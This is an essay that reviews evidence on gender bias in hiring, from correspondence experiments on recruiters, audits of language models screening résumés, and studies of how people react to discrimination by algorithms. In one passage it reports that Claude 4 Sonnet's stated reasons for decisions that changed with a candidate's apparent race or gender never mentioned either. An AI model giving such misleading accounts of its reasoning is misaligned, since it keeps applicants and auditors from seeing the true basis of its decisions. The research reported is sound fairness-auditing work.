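In a correspondence study, researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies and count the replies. They randomly give each application a man's or a woman's name, so the two groups of applications are equally good on average, and a difference in replies that persists across many applications must come from the names.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 companies. Each company's jobs were in different counties, and most jobs received eight applications over several days. Half the applicants had women's names. Within 30 days, 24% of the 83,643 applications led to a contact by voicemail, email or text message.

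Employers contacted men and women at nearly the same rate, with an estimated difference of 0.02 percentage points. The data rule out an average gap of about 0.6 points or more in either direction. The experiment was large enough to detect discrimination, since it found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 points. The gender gap varied by race. Women did 0.7 points better than men among applicants with white names and 0.7 points worse among those with Black names. Neither gap is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, but the difference between them is.

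Individual companies treated men and women much less equally than the average suggests. After removing the variation that chance would produce, Kline and colleagues estimated that the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies, spread about equally on both sides of zero. The gaps were more concentrated than a bell curve would imply, and the fifth of companies with the largest ones accounted for nearly 60% of the contacts lost to gender discrimination. Industry explained about half the variation. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. The pattern held across states and from one wave of applications to the next, so it didn't come only from the preferences of a few local managers.

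Even so, the researchers could confidently name only one company that discriminated against men, a clothing retailer, and none that discriminated against women. With about 500 applications from each sex and a contact rate of 24%, the standard error of one company's gap is about 2.7 points, as large as the typical gap. So an experiment can show that many employers discriminate without identifying which ones.

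### Men's jobs and women's jobs

Earlier experiments disagreed about which sex employers favour, partly because many were small. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, describe one of the first, from 1994, in which 130 applications to restaurants produced a 12.3-point gap in favour of men. Even that gap was not statistically significant. They gathered data from 57 experiments in many countries. Women did better in 37 and men in 20, and on average women were ahead by 1.2 points.

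Galos and Coppock thought that average had little scientific value, because it depends on which jobs researchers happened to study. They recalculated each experiment's gap by occupation and compared it with the share of women in that occupation. Employers favored men in occupations where most workers are men, and women where most are women. The male-dominated jobs pay better on average, so a woman turned away from one usually loses more than a man turned away from a female-dominated job.

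*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US correspondence studies covering 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall. The share of women in an occupation again predicted which sex employers favoured, but in female-dominated jobs only white women, not Black women, had an advantage over men of the same race. This evidence overlaps with Kline and colleagues' experiment, which is one of the 37 studies and supplies about a third of the applications.

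The penalty for women in male-dominated jobs may have disappeared. In *On the trajectory of discrimination*, Schaerer and colleagues (2023) analysed 85 experiments from 1976 to 2020, covering 361,645 applications. In stereotypically male jobs and in mixed ones, the earlier preference for men was gone from 2009 onwards and had, if anything, slightly reversed. In stereotypically female jobs, discrimination against men stayed about the same for four decades. Galos and Coppock still found a penalty for women in male-dominated work, possibly because they pooled old and new experiments. The penalty may also depend on class. A sociologist who described her US experiment in The Society Pages found no discrimination against women who applied for male-dominated middle-class jobs, but some against women who applied for male-dominated working-class jobs such as manufacturing.

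Almost every recent analysis shows a penalty for men in female-dominated jobs, and it can be large. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that researchers in Sweden found women 52% more likely than men to get a positive response in such jobs, and no bias against women in male-dominated or mixed ones. That is an impact ratio of about 0.66 for men, well below four-fifths. Employers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom have also replied to men less often than to women, especially in typically female jobs.

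Schaerer and colleagues asked 312 scientists and 499 members of the public to predict the results of their analysis. Both groups correctly predicted that bias against women had declined but overestimated how much remained. Someone who compares a language model with "the typical recruiter" may therefore imagine a recruiter who favours men more than real recruiters do.

Correspondence studies cover only the start of hiring, because their applicants are fictitious and can't be interviewed. Galos and Coppock point out that a male-dominated firm could invite equal numbers of men and women to interview and then judge the women more harshly, which these studies would not detect.

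### Thirteen models, 48,048 pairs each

Gao and colleagues adapted Kline and colleagues' design for language models. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs, matched to the same mix of large companies, and built profiles with names from the same lists. Each of thirteen models then gave a one-word decision on every profile. In this table a positive gap favours men and a negative gap favours women:

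| Model | Pass rate | Gap in points | 95% interval | Only the man passed | Only the woman passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +1.92 | +1.71 to +2.13 | 1,750 | 827 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | +0.11 | −0.14 to +0.35 | 1,738 | 1,684 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.22 | 1,873 | 1,886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.03 | 499 | 586 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.41 | −0.59 to −0.23 | 819 | 1,016 |
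| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | −0.53 | −0.72 to −0.34 | 834 | 1,087 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −0.63 | −0.85 to −0.42 | 1,200 | 1,502 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −0.67 | −0.91 to −0.43 | 1,208 | 1,531 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | −0.68 | −0.93 to −0.43 | 1,681 | 2,008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | −0.84 | −1.18 to −0.52 | 3,097 | 3,503 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | −1.85 | −2.04 to −1.65 | 597 | 1,484 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | −2.12 | −2.41 to −1.82 | 1,991 | 3,008 |
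| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −5.80 | −6.12 to −5.48 | 1,137 | 3,926 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, clearly favours men. Ten of the twelve later models favour women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and the other two have no detectable gap. Gemma 4's gap of 0.18 points is the least certain, because it fails the stricter threshold that Gao and colleagues use to account for testing many models.

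Most of these gaps are small, with nine of the thirteen under 1 point, including those of all four models released in 2026. If the 25% pass rate of Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, is the average for men and women, it passed about 22% of the men and 28% of the women. Its impact ratio is then about 0.79, the only one in the table below four-fifths. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio is 0.98 because it passed nearly everyone, but women were nearly a quarter more likely than men to be rejected (about 10% compared with 8%).

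Names can change individual decisions even when the gap is near zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,759 pairs, about 8% of the total, passing only the man in about half of them and only the woman in the rest. Some of these differences may come from the particular names rather than the sex they suggest. A small average gap doesn't help an applicant whom the model rejects under one name but would have passed under another.

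Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first pushed models from favouring men to favouring women, and then towards neutrality. The models that favour women also tend to favour Black applicants, which would be consistent with a common cause. But a single 2023 model is weak evidence of how models of that generation behaved. GPT-oss-120b passed 45% of profiles in the gender test but only 13% in the race test, which used the same prompt and postings. Names can't explain so large a difference, so some other setting probably changed between the two runs.

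### Testing the split pairs

The two-proportion z-test doesn't suit these results, because each man's profile has the same contents as a woman's. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, deals with this by ignoring every pair in which both applicants got the same answer:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man passed, and c is the number in which only the woman did. Subtracting 1 is a small correction that matters mainly when there are few pairs. If the applicant's sex made no difference, each pair in which only one applicant passed would be equally likely to favor the man or the woman, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

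For GPT-3.5-turbo, b is 1,750 and c is 827. The difference is 923, which the continuity correction reduces to 922, so χ² is 922² divided by 2,577, or about 330. If you tossed a fair coin 2,577 times, you would expect about 1,289 heads, and 1,750 is 18 standard deviations above that. A z-test on the same pass rates, treating them as if they came from unrelated applicants, would give a gap of only about 10 standard errors. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences between strong and weak résumés.

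A recruiter with exactly the same tendency who judged 200 pairs would pass only the man in about 7 and only the woman in about 3. χ² is then (4 − 1)² / 10, or 0.9, far below 3.84. Fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The recruiter reduces women's chances just as much as the model does, but the test would need about 660 pairs to have an even chance of a significant result.

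The tests measure the models' gaps very precisely, but only on a narrow set of materials. Each posting appears in several pairs, and accounting for this hardly changes Gao and colleagues' intervals. They don't account for repeated names, though. Kline and colleagues' lists contain about 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, so the same few dozen names recur thousands of times. If a handful of those names affect a model's decisions, a different list could produce a different gap.

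### One model, several answers

Findings of gender bias in GPT-3.5 vary greatly with the test. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early audits. One team found that the model favoured men's names when it assessed résumés, another found that it was biased against men when it scored them, and a third detected no gender bias. A fourth found bias against men when the model recommended jobs. The teams tested versions of the same model, but used different résumés, names and instructions.

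*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that models simply switched from favouring men to favouring women in 2024. The study began as a 2024 thesis and tested models from that time or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model was given 120 real résumés under many names and decided whether to hire the candidate for one of a limited number of places. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. This relative difference equals an impact ratio of about 0.87 for men, but the gap in percentage points depends on the overall pass rate.

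They also asked the models what to pay the candidates, and most offered women less. Averaged over industries, the difference was under 3 cents on the dollar for each model. The largest gap was in consulting, where a model called Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. An audit of pass rates alone would have shown that the models favoured women, but would have missed the difference in pay.

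Some small changes to the prompt had large effects on both male and female candidates. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to give reasons, the models hired 15% to 40% fewer candidates, depending on the rest of the prompt. Neither this request nor an instruction to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" reliably reduced the gender gap.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models a bare prompt and real résumés for jobs in information technology. Adding one of four warnings against discrimination nearly eliminated the gaps by race and gender. They then kept the warnings and added text an employer might plausibly include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up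 to 12 points appeared. They consistently favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial gaps.

The combinations that produced gaps were hard to predict. Given a description of Meta, Facebook's owner, three leading models of the time developed gaps when they had to answer yes or no. The gaps went away when the models gave brief reasons first, and came back when they also had to be highly selective. Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity to test whether it was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same.

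Part of the increase probably comes from a lower pass rate. Most candidates passed with the simple prompt, which left little room for a gap. Mistral Small, for instance, passed 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and about 40% with the realistic one, while its racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. If its scores followed a bell curve and names shifted them by a constant amount, the stricter standard alone would raise a 2-point gap to a little under 4. The rest of the increase suggests that the added text made the model respond more strongly to the names.

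Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. Its stated reason for accepting one résumé under a Black woman's name was that the candidate's military experience would transfer to the job. It rejected the same résumé under a white man's name, and one stated reason was that the experience was military.

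A more technical experiment supports the view that the models were reacting to race and gender themselves. Karvonen and Marks compared the internal activity of four freely available models as they read text about different groups, and identified the patterns that distinguished men from women and Black people from white people. When the researchers held those patterns at the midpoint between the groups during résumé screening, every gap fell below 2.5 points. However, the change also raised the overall pass rate of one model, Gemma 3 12B, from about 54% to 67% with the realistic prompt.

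### Whether models copy the human pattern across jobs

Recruiters tend to favour women for jobs held mostly by women, and some models do too. Wang and colleagues gave ten models 300 résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, each labelled male, female or without a gender. Seven models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. The bias was strongest in healthcare, where about 65% of workers worldwide are women.

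The job-wording experiment by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, produced a similar pattern. Women scored an average of 6.72 out of 10 for jobs advertised in competitive language and 7.53 for jobs advertised in cooperative language. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. Women therefore trailed men by only 0.13 points under competitive wording and led them by 0.42 under cooperative wording, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe women's lower score as a penalty. The job descriptions mattered more than the titles. With the titles removed, cooperative language still raised women's scores by 0.69 points, while titles alone made no significant difference.

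A model's gap can therefore depend on which jobs the auditor includes, as in the human experiments. An audit of mostly nursing jobs would probably find more bias against men than an audit of construction jobs, even with the same model.

It is easier to test why a model favors one sex than why a recruiter does. Economists distinguish employers who prefer one sex from those who use sex to guess at something the résumé leaves out, such as experience or skill. Correspondence studies can't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues tried to do so in models by cutting résumés down to roughly 10%, 40% or 60% of their content. If a model were using gender to fill in missing information, its gender gap should grow as the résumé got shorter. For eight of the ten models the gap didn't change, so more detailed applications would probably not have removed the bias.

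### Yes or no, or one of two

The same bias can produce a very small or very large gap, depending on what the model is asked to decide. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and it adds half a point to any résumé with a woman's name. If it passes half the applicants, the bonus changes the result only for résumés just below the cutoff, and the gap is about 2 percentage points. If it must choose between two résumés that are identical except for a man's or woman's name, it picks the woman every time. If it must choose between a man and a woman drawn at random from the whole pool, it picks the woman about 51% of the time, because their scores usually differ by much more than half a point.

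Forced choices between equally qualified candidates, like those in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, can detect even a small preference, but they are a poor way to estimate how many real applicants it affects. If a model picks the woman in 60% of perfectly matched pairs, that doesn't mean its pass rates for real applicants differ by 20 points. The preference matters most when an employer's finalists are almost equally qualified.

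### A vendor compares its own product

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested Match Score, a hiring model, and nine language models on about 10,000 pairings of a real applicant with a job. All four authors work for Eightfold.ai, which makes Match Score. They removed names and other personal details, had each model rate how well each applicant fitted the job, and compared the shares of men and women who scored at or above that model's median.

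Every model's impact ratio for gender was above four-fifths. The language models ranged from 0.850 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.997 for GPT-4o, and Eightfold's Match Score had 0.933. Match Score had a larger gender gap than GPT-4o and a marginally larger one than OpenAI's o3-mini, though it did clearly better than all nine language models on race. The direction of the gender gap also varied. Match Score put 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men in the upper group, while Llama 4 Maverick put 51.8% of women and 55.8% of men there.

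These are raw gaps, so they can't be compared directly with the paired gaps from identical résumés. Eightfold's claim to greater accuracy may also be inflated. Anzenberg and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the employer had advanced the candidate, for example to an on-site interview. If recruiters could see Match Score when they made those decisions, its influence on them would have raised its measured accuracy.

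### A callback is not a one-word answer

Comparing the models' small gaps with either Kline and colleagues' gap of zero or the 2.7-point spread between companies is a shaky way to judge whether recruiters or models are fairer. The first comparison makes recruiters look fairer, and the second favors the models.

Whether an applicant gets a callback depends on a recruiter, a manager and perhaps some software, on an unknown number of competing real applications, and on whether the vacancy has already been filled. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little between the outside firms that run employers' hiring websites, so they thought screening software was unlikely to explain the differences between companies. But they couldn't see who or what had rejected a particular applicant. In Gao and colleagues' test, a model judges one profile at a time, with no competitors, no limit on interviews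 and no description of the work.

The companies contacted 24% of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91%. If GPT-3.5-turbo's scores followed a bell curve and a woman's name lowered them by a constant amount, reducing its pass rate to 24% would widen its gap from 1.92 to about 3.7 points. Under the same assumptions, Claude 3 Haiku's name effect is about one and a half times as strong as GPT-3.5-turbo's, although its raw gap is three times as large.

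The claim that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced human bias fits the evidence on gender poorly. Kline and colleagues found no average preference for men among large employers, so if the model learned to favour men from human writing, it learned a preference that those employers' decisions no longer showed. The claim fits the evidence on race better, because the model favoured white names, as real employers do.

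The spread of the gaps is perhaps the more useful comparison. The thirteen models' gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.7 points between companies. However, nearly all the models' gaps favour women, while the companies' gaps go in both directions. Researchers also chose the models rather than sampling the tools employers use.

Comparing recruiters and models directly would require giving both the same applications, job description and number of interview places. Eightfold's data come closest, because they record which candidates employers took forward, but Anzenberg and colleagues' main results give pass rates by gender only for the software.

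## How people judge the same gap from a person and from a machine

People who learn that a hiring screen marks women down are, on average, somewhat less outraged if an algorithm did it than if a recruiter did. That doesn't mean they prefer algorithms as screeners or would accept a larger gap from one. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read a short story about a company. Researchers change only who did the screening and compare readers' reactions.

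### Less outrage at an algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight such experiments with more than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway. In the most direct one, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, an invented software company that received many applications from women but hired almost none. An audit had traced this to the first screening stage, which rated each application from one to five stars and systematically rated women lower. Some participants read that an HR specialist had given the ratings, and the others that a self-learning algorithm had. They then rated from 0 to 100 how angry, outraged and disgusted they were about the discrimination.

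Outrage averaged 73 among readers of the specialist story and 61, still fairly high, among readers of the algorithm story. The difference was 0.42 times the typical spread of individual answers, a measure called Cohen's d. A randomly chosen reader of the specialist story would be more outraged than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story about 62% of the time.

The other comparisons of a human with an ordinary algorithm came out the same way:

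| What people rated | People analysed | Scale | Human | Algorithm | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination, US | 770 | 0–100 | 73.4 | 61.1 | 0.42 |
| Outrage, US and Canada | 783, in four groups | 1–7 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.28 |
| Outrage, UK | about 1,275 | 1–7 | 6.22 | 5.93 | 0.26 |
| Outrage, Norwegian technology workers | 155 | 1–7 | 6.60 | 6.16 | 0.34 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination, men only | 225 | 0–100 | 66.6 | 49.1 | 0.61 |

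For the first two results, Bigman and colleagues recruited a second round of participants because the differences in the first round were not significant. Adding participants for this reason makes a false positive more likely, even though they registered the extension in advance. A false positive is still unlikely to explain a difference as clear as the one in the AeonTech experiment. The UK survey, a separate replication, avoids this problem because an unrelated study had fixed its sample size.

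The UK effect came mostly from men. In an earlier draft, Bigman and colleagues report that men's outrage fell from 6.06 for a human to 5.62 for an algorithm. Women's fell only from 6.39 to 6.23, a drop just short of statistical significance. Women, who are most likely to be harmed by such a screen, may therefore distinguish less between a human and an algorithm, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

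### Why the motive matters

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged because they don't believe an algorithm is prejudiced. When 230 Americans read the AeonTech story, they rated the algorithm's prejudice at 54 out of 100 and the specialist's at 72. They also rated the algorithm as more objective (51 against 25), although both had treated women the same way. In the larger experiment, the difference in outrage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how prejudiced each reader thought the screener was.

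That analysis can't establish causation, so another experiment varied the apparent motive. Some readers learned that the algorithm came from a firm known for hostility to women, where men earned more than women. Others learned that it came from a firm founded and run by women, with equal pay. In both stories, the algorithm penalised women's résumés in the same way. Outrage was 5.83 out of 7 for the sexist firm's algorithm, about the same as for a human, and 4.96 for the egalitarian firm's. But some of the extra outrage may have been at the sexist firm itself.

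Another test fits the theory less well. Bigman and colleagues described one algorithm as a calculating tool and another as having developed its own tastes and preferences, "just like a human". Readers thought the humanlike algorithm more prejudiced (60 against 46), but their outrage averaged 52 in both cases. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more, which would offset the effect of seeming prejudiced. Language models can hold a conversation, so they may seem more human than the star-rating tool in these stories, which makes people's reactions to them hard to predict.

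*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The conference abstract gives no scenarios or effect sizes, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. But Bigman is an author of both works, and it would be unwise to assume that everyone believes machines are unprejudiced.

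### Whether the employer gets off more lightly

People may react less strongly when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, yet end up no less outraged at the company. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people about a company called AeonTech before and after revealing that its screening disadvantaged women. Outrage at the company began at 24 out of 100 if it used an algorithm and 11 if it used a human specialist, because some people already disliked automated screening. After the news, outrage rose by 41 points to 65 for the algorithm and by 49 points to 60 for the specialist. The difference between the two final scores could be due to chance.

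When 211 people compared two companies side by side, they judged the one using an algorithm a little less harshly for discriminating than the one using human recruiters (54 against 60). They also gave it less credit for treating women well (an average positive rating of 42 against 51). An employer who replaces biased recruiters with a fairer model may therefore get less praise than one who finds fairer recruiters.

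The Norwegian technology workers were less outraged at an algorithm than at a human, but showed no detectable difference in what they wanted done about it. They were about as likely in either case to want the company to apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. They were also about as likely to want the algorithm discarded as to want the human fired. The experiment had only 155 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference.

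The effect on liability is larger. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination, and explained that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. The men thought the company less liable when an algorithm had done the screening. That is a sensible application of the definition if they thought an algorithm has no motive. They did not say whether the company should be liable for disparate impact, which requires no motive.

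*When AI is sexist* raises the possibility that people also underestimate the harm when AI discriminates. In that study, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave people in Türkiye and the United States invented news reports about discrimination against women. The 337 readers in Türkiye rated the threat to women at 5.56 out of 7 when "industry experts" discriminated and 4.52 when AI systems did. The difference was smaller among the 342 American readers. Readers of the two kinds of report did not differ significantly in how much discrimination they saw, so the lower threat rating for AI doesn't seem to come from failing to notice it. They may have assumed that discrimination by AI is rarer, an explanation Akay and colleagues could not rule out.

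Akay and colleagues also asked people how willing they were to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. The answers were about the same whether people had read about human discrimination, automated discrimination or an unrelated topic. Since even reading about human discrimination didn't make people more willing to act, the experiment provides little evidence about whether automation makes them less willing.

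### Being the person judged

An applicant usually sees one decision and no audit. In six experiments with more than 2,500 people, Chao and Choi, who did their research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied how people judge a single decision. Participants imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their project, with a bonus or promotion at stake. They then learned that a manager or an AI system had decided for or against them. When they lost, they thought the decision was fairer and were more willing to accept it if it came from the AI, but when they won, they thought it was equally fair from either.

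The difference disappeared when Chao and Choi reminded people that AI often copies human biases. This finding and the results on sexist programmers both suggest that the machine's advantage depends on its seeming impartial. General knowledge of AI may not have the same effect. Among the Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, less outraged when an algorithm discriminated.

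The University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) reports that people also object less to prices based on age or gender when they know an algorithm set them. Alix Barasch, one of the researchers, said people feel less judged by an algorithm than by a human.

People may accept an algorithm's decisions and still not want it to judge them. Bigman and colleagues' draft reanalyses a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 2,090 American adults read about a computer program that would score and rank job applicants without human involvement. About 76% said they wouldn't want to apply for a job that used it. Fewer than 2% of those gave concerns about fairness or bias as a reason, so most seem to have objected for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Among those who would apply, 43% said the program would be fairer or less biased.

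Women are more likely to choose an algorithm over a human assessor when the human is a man. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, asked 76 unemployed women whether a person or an algorithm should assess their chances of finding work. The women could earn a 50-cent bonus if their assessment beat another participant's. When the human assessor was a man, 66% chose the algorithm, compared with 39% when the assessor was a woman. In a second experiment, where 164 women imagined applying for a job, the figures were 46% and 25%. A third experiment, on promotion, found a smaller difference that was barely significant.

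Pethig and Kroenung attribute this to perceived objectivity, and the third experiment weakly supports that explanation. Suspicion of a male recruiter makes women more willing to use an algorithm, but even when the alternative was a man, fewer than half the women in the imagined application chose the algorithm. Only a third of all participants did.

### Mistakes and prejudice

Older research seems to contradict the outrage finding. Pethig and Kroenung reviewed 17 studies and found that people regularly prefer human judgment to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm may be better. This preference, called algorithm aversion, is stronger in moral decisions, in tasks that seem to need subjective judgment, and after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake. People were happy to rely on algorithms in two of the studies, one about numerical tasks with a right answer and the other about investment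 advice.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the kind of failure being judged. People can see that a forecast is wrong without asking about anyone's motive. They can excuse a human forecaster who had a bad day, while the same error may make an algorithm look defective. But much of the outrage at discrimination depends on the suspected motive, so a person who seems to dislike women looks worse than a program that produces the same ratings.

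Comparisons of matched human and machine cases, many of them outside hiring, support this account. People tend to think that a person intended a harm either a great deal or hardly at all, while they rate a machine's intention at about the same level from case to case. They therefore excuse machines less than people for accidents, but more for harm that looks deliberate. AeonTech's specialist systematically marked women down, which readers can easily take as deliberate. Readers might well have forgiven a recruiter more readily than software for accidentally deleting a folder of women's applications.

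It may also matter whether people see one case or a statistic. Bigman and colleagues told readers that an audit had found a pattern, so the disadvantage to women was clear. Chao and Choi's participants saw only one decision and could easily believe that the AI had been impartial. A woman rejected by a model may accept the result as fair, then be angry when an audit shows that the model marks women down. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly, but a difference between them would explain how an unfair model could cause few complaints from applicants and a scandal once somebody measured the gap.

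### What people compare the machine with

Reactions to a model also depend on whether people have recruiters in mind. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey by Stoeckel, Lyons and colleagues of 11,000 people in eight European countries about hiring for public-sector jobs. Respondents said how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters. A random half, who were asked about recruiters first, viewed AI more favourably than those asked about AI first. Those who began with AI became more critical of human recruiters.

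Both effects favour AI, regardless of how a particular system performs. The university's summary gives no effect sizes, so the shift may be small. Still, an employer who wants staff to accept a model could first present evidence of recruiters' bias, and an opponent could present the model's gap alone. An honest comparison would show people the pass rates from both recruiters and the model for the same kind of job.

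People can be less outraged by an algorithm's bias and still learn from it. A researcher writing in Good Good Good describes nine experiments in which people rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, and seeing bias in an algorithm helped them recognise and correct biases of their own. If the same happens in hiring, a recruiter shown a model's preference for men might notice a similar preference in their past decisions.

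### Gaps in favour of women

Most of these experiments describe a screen that disadvantages women, while most of the language models released since 2024 slightly favour them. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 598 Americans about a program that recommends applicants for interviews. One version was equally likely to recommend similarly qualified people from any group, another favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination, and another favoured groups that had historically been favoured. A final version did not mention groups.

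People most liked the algorithm that treated groups equally and least liked the one that favoured historically advantaged groups. The kind of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings, after allowing for the other factors the experiment varied. Conservatives and liberals agreed about the equal algorithm but not about the one that favoured disadvantaged groups. Liberals rated it about as highly as the equal one, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the advantaged. Telling people about past discrimination in hiring didn't change their ratings.

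These results make it unlikely that people would agree on one limit for gaps in both directions. Some liberals might accept a 2-point advantage for women that they would reject for men, while many conservatives would object to both. But Lima and colleagues didn't name the groups in the story. Across this experiment and a similar one about bail, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities when asked who is marginalised, and only 23% mentioned women or men, so people might react differently to a gender gap.

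### Outrage is not a limit

None of these experiments measured how large a gap people would accept. AeonTech hires almost no women, so readers' reactions to it tell us little about how they would judge a screen that passes 50% of men and 48% of women. Lima and colleagues describe an algorithm as "more likely" to recommend one group without saying how much more likely. A reader who objects strongly might object to any preference, however small, or might be imagining a large one.

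The AeonTech figures show that outrage ratings don't convert simply into a limit on the gap. Suppose outrage at the company rises in a straight line as the gap widens, from people's first rating to their second, and people call a gap unacceptable once outrage reaches 40 out of 100. Outrage would reach 40 about two-fifths of the way to AeonTech's gap if the company used the algorithm, and nearly three-fifths of the way if it used the specialist. People would then tolerate a smaller gap from the algorithm because they disliked automated screening to begin with.

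Outrage at the discrimination itself suggests the opposite, that people would tolerate a larger gap from the algorithm. If outrage is zero when there is no gap and rises in a straight line to 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, it reaches 40 at about 55% of the gap that produced those scores for the specialist and 65% for the algorithm. Both calculations rest on untested assumptions, and the cutoff of 40 is arbitrary.

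A direct test would vary the gap in pass rates as well as the screener. Researchers could show people gaps of 1, 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, say whether the applicants had the same qualifications, and ask how large a gap should require the employer to change its screening. They could then see whether people set different limits for a recruiter and a model, or set the same limit but feel angrier when a recruiter exceeds it.

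## Whether a model should be held to a stricter limit than a recruiter

A regulator can't work out what limit to set from how outraged people feel. Suppose a regulator allows recruiters a gap in pass rates of up to 3 percentage points between equally qualified men and women, but allows a language model only 1 point. A 2-point gap would then be acceptable only from a recruiter, though in both cases a woman's chance of passing is 2 points lower than an equally qualified man's. Anyone who defends the stricter limit for models has to name a difference from recruiters that makes a model's gap more harmful or harder to excuse.

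### Five million applications

For the same gap and the same number of applications, one model passes over as many women as many recruiters would together. A popular model may screen far more people than any one recruiter, but its total looks larger only because nobody adds up the recruiters' totals. If a model screens 5 million applications from women with a 2-point gap, 100,000 fewer of them pass than would at the men's rate. If 10,000 recruiters each read 500 women's applications with the same gap, each passes ten fewer women, which also adds up to 100,000.

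Real recruiters' gaps vary, however. Kline and colleagues found an average gap near zero at large US companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies. If 5 million women's applications went evenly to companies like these, and the gaps followed a bell curve, women would lose about 54,000 callbacks at companies that favour men and gain about as many at companies that favour women. If a model had the same 2-point gap against women at every company, women would only lose callbacks. The gains don't compensate the women who lose callbacks, but a woman who applies widely will probably apply to companies of both kinds.

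Before testing, the gap from a single model is also more uncertain than the average gap from many recruiters. The gaps of the thirteen models that Gao and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which would mean 90,000 passes among 5 million women. If 10,000 recruiters varied as much as companies do, and independently of each other, their average gap would have a standard deviation of only 0.027 points, or about 1,350 passes. That is a good reason to test a widely used model before employers adopt it and after every update. Testing removes most of this uncertainty, though, and a measured gap of 2 points is no worse from a model than from recruiters.

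Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, give a similar reply to the argument from scale. They argue that some people's decisions also affect millions, such as those of judges on a national supreme court, so the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They were writing about how much explanation a decision-maker owes people, but the reply also applies to gaps in pass rates. On that view, a company with a million applicants a year should meet a stricter standard than a small firm, even if it uses only human recruiters.

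### The same answer from every employer

Scale matters more when a rejected applicant has nowhere else to apply. Correlated rejection occurs when many employers turn down the same person because they use the same system. Suppose a woman applies to four firms that each pass half of their applicants. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all four reject her is about 6%. If they share a model that gives every firm the same result, the chance is 50%.

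In both cases, 100 such women get 200 passes between them. About 94 of the women get at least one pass if the decisions are independent, but with a shared verdict, 50 get four passes each and the other 50 get none.

Sharing a verdict also changes what a small gender gap does. Here men pass at 50% and women at 48%:

| Firms applied to | Men rejected by all, independent firms | Women rejected by all, independent firms | Men rejected by all, shared verdict | Women rejected by all, shared verdict |
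|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 50% | 52% |
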